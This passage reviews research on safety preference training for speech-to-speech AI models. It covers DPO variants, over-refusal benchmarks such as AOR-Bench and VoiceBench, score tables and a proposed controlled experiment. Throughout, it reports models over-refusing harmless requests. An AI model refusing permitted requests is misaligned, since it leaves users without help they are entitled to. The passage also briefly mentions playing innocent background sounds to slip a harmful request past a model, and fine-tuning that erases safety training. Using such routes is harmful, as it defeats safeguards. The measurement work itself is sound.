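Training on all four sets of preference pairs made the speech clearer and more natural, but its emotion matched the human speakers' less closely. Without the emotion pairs, the word error rate fell further, to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues think the content judge favoured safe, generic replies, which left less room for expression. They also saw some replies that were too cautious to move the conversation forward, even though none of the four sets was about safety.

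They applied the method to a duplex model as well, which alternates between short blocks of listening and speaking. The judge scores a complete reply, but the model produces it in blocks, so the researchers add up the blocks' log probabilities:

ln π(reply) = Σ ln π(block | everything heard and said before that block)

They then use this sum in the DPO loss. Training the duplex model this way raised the judge's score only from 5.95 to 6.00, though other measures of its wording improved more. The paper reports no audio quality results for the duplex model and no tests of refusals or over-refusal for any model.

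A developer could extend the method to safety by adding pairs of safe and unsafe texts to teach the model what to say, and pairs of clear and unclear recordings of the same refusal to teach it to speak intelligibly. Later work on Moshi has instead used reinforcement learning to improve conversational interaction; *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex trained this way.

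### Preference training for a spoken style

DPO can also make replies easier to listen to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train a Japanese model that takes speech as input and replies in text, which a separate synthesiser would have to read aloud. Spoken and written Japanese differ considerably, so the preferred replies were short and conversational, while the rejected ones were longer or contained lists and other formatting.

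Their loss combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred reply:

L = w × L_DPO + (1 − w) × L_fine-tuning

Among the values of w tested, from 0.5 to 0.99, higher values generally gave better spoken style. This suggests that training on the contrast between the two styles helped more than only copying good examples.

On a test of 34 spoken-style questions, the model scored 2.91 out of 5 before DPO training and 2.97 after. With an instruction to use spoken language in the system prompt, it scored 2.94 before training and 3.44 after. The prompt alone cut the average reply from 326 words to 66, so a developer who only wants shorter replies may not need DPO. Training lowered the score for written-style answers from 3.97 to 3.78.

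Zhao, Liu and colleagues don't report a safety test or a separate over-refusal rate. A developer could use similar pairs to teach better spoken refusals, with a short explanation as the preferred reply and a long, formatted apology as the rejected one. Because both replies would decline the request, the developer would still need other pairs to teach the model when to refuse.

### Over-refusal after safety DPO

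Experiments on text models suggest that safety DPO can make a model too cautious. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared several training methods across eight model families. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, were among the most effective at reducing harmful compliance, but they also increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred reply becomes less likely during training. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. In the earlier example, log ratios of +2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.007. Log ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, although both replies have become less likely. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may be stock refusals or poor answers.

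Cherednichenko and Klypa add a penalty for moving either reply away from its original probability:

penalty = Σ ln cosh(½ × log ratio)

The sum covers both replies in the pair. The penalty is 1.29 for the first set of values and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the first. Their method also gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In their tests, it reduced harmful compliance nearly as much as DPO, with less over-refusal and better answers. They tuned the settings for their own method but used published defaults for the others, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

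The choice of preferred replies may matter as much as the loss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that training a text model on human-written refusals, which were unlike anything the model would normally write, inflated its refusal rate and damaged its other abilities. Training on refusals the model generated itself avoided both problems, though the report gives no figures for the comparison. Wu and colleagues used Mistral to write Moshi's preferred replies, so they may have introduced a similar mismatch.

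Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, also built preference pairs from the text model's own replies. They generated 50 candidates for each request and preferred ones that were both safe and helpful, which tends to exclude bare refusals. For Vicuna, harmful compliance on AdvBench was 3.53% with these pairs and 7.56% with standard ones. For Mistral-7B, both kinds of pair brought it below 0.2%. The researchers tested over-refusal only after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether their DPO pairs reduce it.

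Their results also show that a model can easily lose what it learned from DPO. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless text instructions, Mistral-7B complied with 71% of the harmful requests, compared with 75% when it had learned from standard pairs. If a developer teaches refusals with DPO and then trains the model to speak, the model could lose most of them, so safety DPO should come late in the conversion.

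Other researchers have focused on overfitting, in which a model learns its training pairs too closely and does worse on new requests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust how strongly each reply in a pair affects training, because a text model may learn more from one than from the other. They report better safety with competitive general ability.

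DPO does not always increase over-refusal, however. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a text model in Hausa that was already trained to refuse through supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO reduced over-refusal to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were in poor Hausa, because DPO rewards making a refusal more likely than the alternative, regardless of how well it is written. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also found that DPO alone made text models safer but damaged their writing, and that supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented the damage.

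No one has published a test of these remedies on a speech model. They would be fairly easy to try with Wu and colleagues' loss, which scores only text tokens. A developer could also add pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless request is preferred over a refusal, to teach the model when to answer as well as when to decline.

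## Checking that harmless requests still get useful answers

Any method that teaches refusals, including safety DPO, can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests won't reveal this, so developers also need to test the model on requests it should answer.

### Most refusals can fall on harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a voice assistant receives 100,000 requests and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that it refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones.

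| Type of request | Received | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 19,980 | 79,920 |

Of the 20,075 refusals, 19,980 (99.5%) are of harmless requests. Raising the refusal rate on harmful requests to 99% would prevent four more harmful answers, while lowering over-refusal by one percentage point would get 999 more harmless requests answered. These counts alone aren't enough to decide which improvement matters more, because one harmful answer can do much more damage than refusing a question about the weather.

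An over-refusal rate of 20% is realistic mainly for harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, safety training gave two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, a defence success rate above 90% on toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. If 2% of the harmless requests in the example sound dangerous, and the assistant refuses a fifth of those and none of the others, it wrongly refuses about 400 requests instead of 19,980. Even then, 81% of its refusals are of harmless requests. To estimate the effect on users, a developer needs separate over-refusal rates for ordinary and dangerous-sounding requests, and an idea of how common each kind is.

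*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that text models over-refuse because, in learning to refuse harmful requests, they pick up on cues in the wording, some of which are harmless. In the burglary question, for example, a model might learn to react to "the best way to" as well as to "break into someone's house". However, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing remedies are effective but do little to explain why models trained on correct labels still reject harmless requests. Developers have to test for wrongful refusals because they can't reliably predict which requests a model will wrongly refuse.

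### An acceptance test in four steps

The test should begin with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because models are most likely to over-refuse those. The harmless part of XSTest is one source of written prompts, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar collection, OR-Bench. A speech synthesiser can read these prompts aloud. For each kind of harmful request in the safety training data, the developer should also add a similar harmless one, such as the door-lock question for the burglary question, and test the model on both. A model that refuses both has probably learned to react to the subject rather than the harm.

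Some of these recordings should include the corrections people make while speaking, such as "How do I break into, I mean, get back into my flat?" VoiceBench (Chen et al.) found that, on ordinary questions, such corrections lowered the average score of six assistants' written answers from 3.74 to 3.27 out of 5. It didn't test whether corrections also cause wrongful refusals.

The second step is to ask ordinary spoken questions, which the model should almost never refuse. The developer also needs to score the answers, because a model that doesn't refuse can still give useless answers. Recordings should include real speakers and imperfect speech. In Chen and colleagues' tests, mispronounced words lowered the average score to 2.98, while grammatical mistakes lowered it only to 3.64.

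A model that transcribes speech accurately may still answer spoken requests poorly, so its answers need to be checked separately. Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 1.6% on clear read speech, slightly lower than the Whisper recogniser's 1.8%. Yet it averaged 55.26 out of 100 on VoiceBench's spoken requests, while a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 averaged 76.77.

Instruction following comes third, because conversion to speech can damage it badly. LLaMA-Omni uses the same Llama 3.1 backbone as that cascade, but on IFEval, which asks for answers in a particular format, its score fell from 50.96 with typed requests to 14.87 with spoken ones, while the cascade's fell from 76.72 to 69.54. A model that follows instructions this poorly may also ignore a written safety prompt. Some IFEval requests call for output that is hard to speak, such as Markdown formatting, so instructions that a listener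 can check, such as answering in one sentence or in Spanish, suit a speech-to-speech model better.

The last step is to run the same requests on the model as it was before safety training. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a text reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while two versions with added safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%, so almost all of the over-refusal came from the safety training.

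Because both versions receive the same requests, the developer can count which answers changed. In an invented example with 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original model refuses 15. The safety-trained model answers 5 of those but refuses 30 others, so it refuses 40 in total. Over-refusal rises by 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points. The developer can use the 30 new refusals to decide what kind of harmless examples to add to the training data.

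For a speech-to-speech model, the developer should run all four steps with speech output switched on and score both the model's own text and transcripts of its audio. Someone should also listen to a sample, since a transcript can't show whether an answer was pleasant or easy to follow. Ideally, the developer should decide how much loss is acceptable before seeing any results.

### AOR-Bench tests requests that background sound makes harmless

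Some requests are harmless only because of what is happening around the speaker. In an invented example, "How do I finish him off before he gets up?" is alarming on its own but ordinary over the sounds of a video game. AOR-Bench tests whether audio models recognise such situations. Yang and colleagues, a different team from the developers of RRS, released it in June 2026.

The researchers wrote scripts for 50 scenes in six categories: agriculture, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They generated videos of the scenes with Sora 2 and kept only the sound. An audio model such as Gemini 3 then described each scene and suggested requests that would sound harmful without that context. The researchers reviewed and revised these, and a panel of four language models judged whether each request was harmless in its scene.

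A synthesiser read ten requests for each scene, producing 500 recordings with background sound and 500 with the same speech alone. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brought the collection to 3,000 harmless samples. Three annotators checked 50 of the recordings and judged 92.0% of the speech-only versions harmful and 95.3% of the versions with background sound harmless. Even a careful model might therefore refuse a few of the supposedly harmless samples.

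The benchmark combines two rates in its MB-Score:

MB-Score = 2 × T × (1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

T is the refusal rate when the model hears only the speech, and O is the over-refusal rate when it also hears the background. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0. Yang and colleagues report O and the MB-Score for 12 models. The values of T in the table come from solving the equation for T.

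| Model | Over-refusal, with background | Refusal rate, speech alone | MB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | 82.6% | 47.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% | 68.8% | 58.71 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4% | 56.8% | 55.68 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 44.2% | 56.0% | 55.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 55.6% | 55.90 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 41.6% | 48.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.2% | 54.16 |
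| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 90.4% | 78.90 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 26.8% | 63.6% | 68.06 |
| GPT-Audio-mini | 20.2% | 26.0% | 39.22 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0% | 41.2% | 54.84 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 83.4% | 82.80 |

Several of these models can speak, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether the replies they scored were written or spoken. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, judged the wording and counted statements of inability, such as "I cannot see", as refusals. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore come from confusion rather than caution.

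Their four main findings are:

- Over-refusal is widespread, with every model refusing at least 17.8% of the harmless recordings.
- Models make too little use of background sound. Adding a written description of the scene lowered the average over-refusal rate of every model.
- Models differ in how well they balance over-refusal against safety. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio have the best MB-Scores.
- System prompts matter. A prompt emphasising safety generally produced the most refusals, up to 100% in some cases, though MiMo-Audio hardly changed.

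GPT-Audio is an extreme case of the second finding. It refused 41.6% of the requests without background sound and 42.8% with it, so the sounds that made the requests harmless did not reduce its refusals.

Across all 12 models, the correlation between over-refusal and the refusal rate on speech alone is weak, at about 0.25. Without Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, it rises to about 0.77. For most of these models, more safety came with more over-refusal. The two exceptions suggest that this isn't inevitable, but they may not have understood the scenes. The background could have made the speech harder to follow, or led the models to describe the sounds instead of answering. Yang and colleagues counted refusals without measuring whether the other replies were useful, so their results can't rule this out.

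System prompts can affect over-refusal, so a developer who uses a written prompt to restore refusals, as Roh and colleagues did after fine-tuning on harmless data, should repeat the over-refusal tests with that prompt in place.

Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked models to describe the background, identify the request and infer the speaker's intent before answering. It cut over-refusal from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio, from 43.2% to 20.6% for MiMo-V2-Omni and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3. They don't report how the prompt affected refusals of harmful requests, or explain why Gemini 3's starting rate was lower than in the main test. Reasoning first would also delay a spoken reply, and a user could exploit the prompt by playing innocent background sounds during a harmful request. The researchers also steered three open models away from refusal, which reduced over-refusal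 somewhat but also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

The results by category are less certain because they come from few scenes. Kimi-Audio refused 63.6% of the agriculture recordings but only 2.5% of the cooking ones, which came from just four scenes. AOR-Bench is most relevant to assistants that people use in kitchens, at work or while playing games. It doesn't replace tests of requests that are harmless because of their wording.

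### The nine parts of VoiceBench

VoiceBench covers ordinary questions, instruction following and refusals. The published paper describes eight parts. The last column below gives the approximate score out of 100 for a model that guesses or gives worthless answers.

| Part | Content | Requests | Voices | Score without ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests | 636 | Synthetic | 20 |
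| CommonEval | Open-ended questions | 200 | Real | 20 |
| SD-QA | Factual questions in various accents | 553 | Real | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice elementary science | 455 | Synthetic | 25 |
| MMSU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 3,074 | Synthetic | 25 |
| BBH | Reasoning questions with two possible answers | 1,000 | Real | 50 |
| IFEval | Instructions about the form of an answer | 345 | Synthetic | 0 |
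| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | Synthetic | Depends on refusals |

NVIDIA's comparison includes a ninth part, WildVoice, which contains more open-ended requests. A language model scores the open-ended answers from 1 to 5, and VoiceBench multiplies these scores by 20 before averaging, so the worst possible answer earns 20 points rather than 0.

This makes low averages look better than they are. Suppose a model guesses on every multiple-choice and reasoning question, gets no credit for factual questions or instructions, gives the worst possible open-ended answers and refuses all of AdvBench. Its average over the nine parts would be 28.9, compared with 29.5 for Moshi.

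A model that refused every request would average about 17.8 on VoiceBench, so the benchmark penalises blanket refusal. But it has no set of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, so a model could refuse many such requests and still score well.

VoiceBench scores only text replies, because some assistants can't speak and transcribing speech could introduce errors. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues listed tests of spoken replies as future work. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) includes separate scores for speech quality, so it could fill part of this gap.

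### Six speaking models side by side

The *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* paper compares six systems that can listen while they speak. In this table, the open-ended parts keep their 1–5 scale, and the other parts and the average are out of 100.

| Part | Moshi | PersonaPlex | Freeze-Omni | DuplexCascade | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | VoiceChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
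| CommonEval | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| WildVoice | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| SD-QA | 15.6 | 18.8 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.9 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 56.0 | 87.7 | 61.3 |
| MMSU | 24.0 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 52.9 | 66.7 | 46.1 |
| BBH | 47.4 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| IFEval | 10.1 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 43.4 | 80.6 | 19.3 |
| AdvBench | 44.2 | 8.1 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
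| Average | 29.5 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.4 | 76.1 | 55.1 |

DuplexCascade uses separate recognition, text and synthesis systems, so it is a cascade rather than a speech-to-speech model.

The average includes the AdvBench refusal rate. To measure ability alone, we can multiply the average by 9, subtract the AdvBench score and divide by 8. This works for all six models and avoids most of the rounding error in the 1–5 scores.

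| Model | Source of the scores | Average | Average without AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Public VoiceBench leaderboard | 29.5 | 27.7 |
| PersonaPlex | DuplexCascade's developers | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Public VoiceBench leaderboard | 55.2 | 49.9 |
| DuplexCascade | Its own developers | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Developers of Raon-Speech, another speech model | 76.1 | 73.3 |
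| VoiceChat | NVIDIA, its developer | 55.1 | 49.5 |

The order stays the same, but some gaps change. PersonaPlex's lead over Moshi grows from about 1 point to nearly 6. VoiceChat's lead over PersonaPlex shrinks from 24.5 points to about 16, because VoiceChat refuses far more harmful requests.

The Raon-Speech team used GPT-5.4 to judge MiniCPM-o 4.5's answers on the three open-ended parts of VoiceBench, while the official setup uses GPT-4o-mini. NVIDIA therefore warns that those scores and the average are not directly comparable with the official ones. MiniCPM-o's multiple-choice scores don't depend on this judge.

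### Why the table cannot rank the four routes

Freeze-Omni, which kept its text model frozen, and VoiceChat, which learned refusals through supervised fine-tuning, have almost the same average. This doesn't show that the two methods work equally well, because the models also have different backbones, training data and speech components. NVIDIA credits VoiceChat's better results on knowledge-intensive questions to its 9-billion-parameter backbone and broader training data. VoiceChat's "VoiceBench-targeted" conversations may have helped too.

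The table also leaves out the backbones' scores on typed requests, so it doesn't show how much ability each model lost. Freeze-Omni scored close to chance on both sets of multiple-choice questions even though its backbone never changed. The questions may be too long for the speech route to handle well. A frozen backbone can refuse 97.3% of short harmful requests and still be unable to use much of its knowledge when the user speaks.

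Some models may fail to refuse because they don't understand the request. This is plausible for Moshi, which scored low throughout, but poor understanding can't explain every missing refusal. PersonaPlex gave better open-ended answers than Moshi and refused far fewer harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' results for DiVA and LLaMA-Omni show this more clearly. DiVA's written answers to spoken AlpacaEval requests scored 3.67 out of 5 and LLaMA-Omni's scored 3.70, so LLaMA-Omni evidently understood ordinary spoken requests about as well as DiVA did. Yet DiVA refused nearly all the spoken AdvBench requests, while LLaMA-Omni refused very few.

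To find out why a model failed to refuse harmful requests, testers can ask it to repeat or summarise each one. If it can't, it probably needs better speech understanding, but if it can, the problem is more likely to be in its refusals. Summarising a request accurately and then giving a harmful answer would also be a serious failure.

The table has no over-refusal scores, so a model that refuses every request on a sensitive subject would look as safe as one that recognises harm accurately.

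### A controlled comparison of the four routes

None of the studies discussed here tests all four routes on the same backbone. In most cases, RRS and SARSteer reduced helpfulness only slightly. Updating the backbone lowered reasoning scores in Hu and colleagues' ablation, while preference training improved both safety and knowledge in Moshi. However, these results come from different models and tests.

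A fair experiment would start with one text model that reliably refuses harmful typed requests and rarely refuses harmless ones. The researchers would convert it into five speech-to-speech models with the same encoder, speech generator and voice:

| Version | Backbone during training | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Updated | None |
| Freezing | Frozen | None |
| Representation matching | Updated | Pull the internal states for speech toward those for its transcript |
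| Distillation | Updated | Match the original text model's replies, then speak them |
| Preference training | Updated | Prefer safe spoken replies to unsafe ones |

Each of the last four versions changes one part of the control's training. A later round could test combinations, such as representation matching with a frozen backbone.

All five versions should receive the same recordings, including the harmful requests and their harmless partners. Otherwise, distillation or preference training might perform better only because those models were trained on more harmful speech. The control, frozen and matching versions could use the harmful recordings for transcription, without example refusals. All versions should also get a similar amount of training, and the researchers should repeat each one with at least three random seeds, because small changes in training can greatly affect refusals, as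 Roh and colleagues found with Kimi-Audio.

The researchers would test the original backbone with typed requests and all five versions with typed and spoken ones. For spoken output, they would transcribe the audio and have the same judge score every version without knowing which one produced the reply. The tests should cover:

- harmful requests, counting refusals, harmful answers, deflections and unintelligible replies separately;
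- harmless requests that sound dangerous, including some that background sound makes harmless;
- ordinary questions, reasoning and instruction following, scored without adding in the refusal rate;
- a sample of replies for people to listen to, checking that refusals are clear and suitable in tone.

Some test recordings should come from real speakers whose voices are not in the training data. If two versions give different outcomes on 80 of 1,000 harmless requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their over-refusal rates is at most about 1.8 percentage points.

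Comparing one result per method could still be misleading, because results depend on how strong developers make the preference training and how heavily they weight the matching or distillation loss. If one version refuses 95% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, and another refuses 90% and 6%, neither is clearly better. Training each adjustable method at several strengths would let the researchers compare over-refusal and ability at the same refusal rate on harmful requests. Freezing has no such setting, so they would compare the other methods with it at the refusal rate the frozen version reaches.
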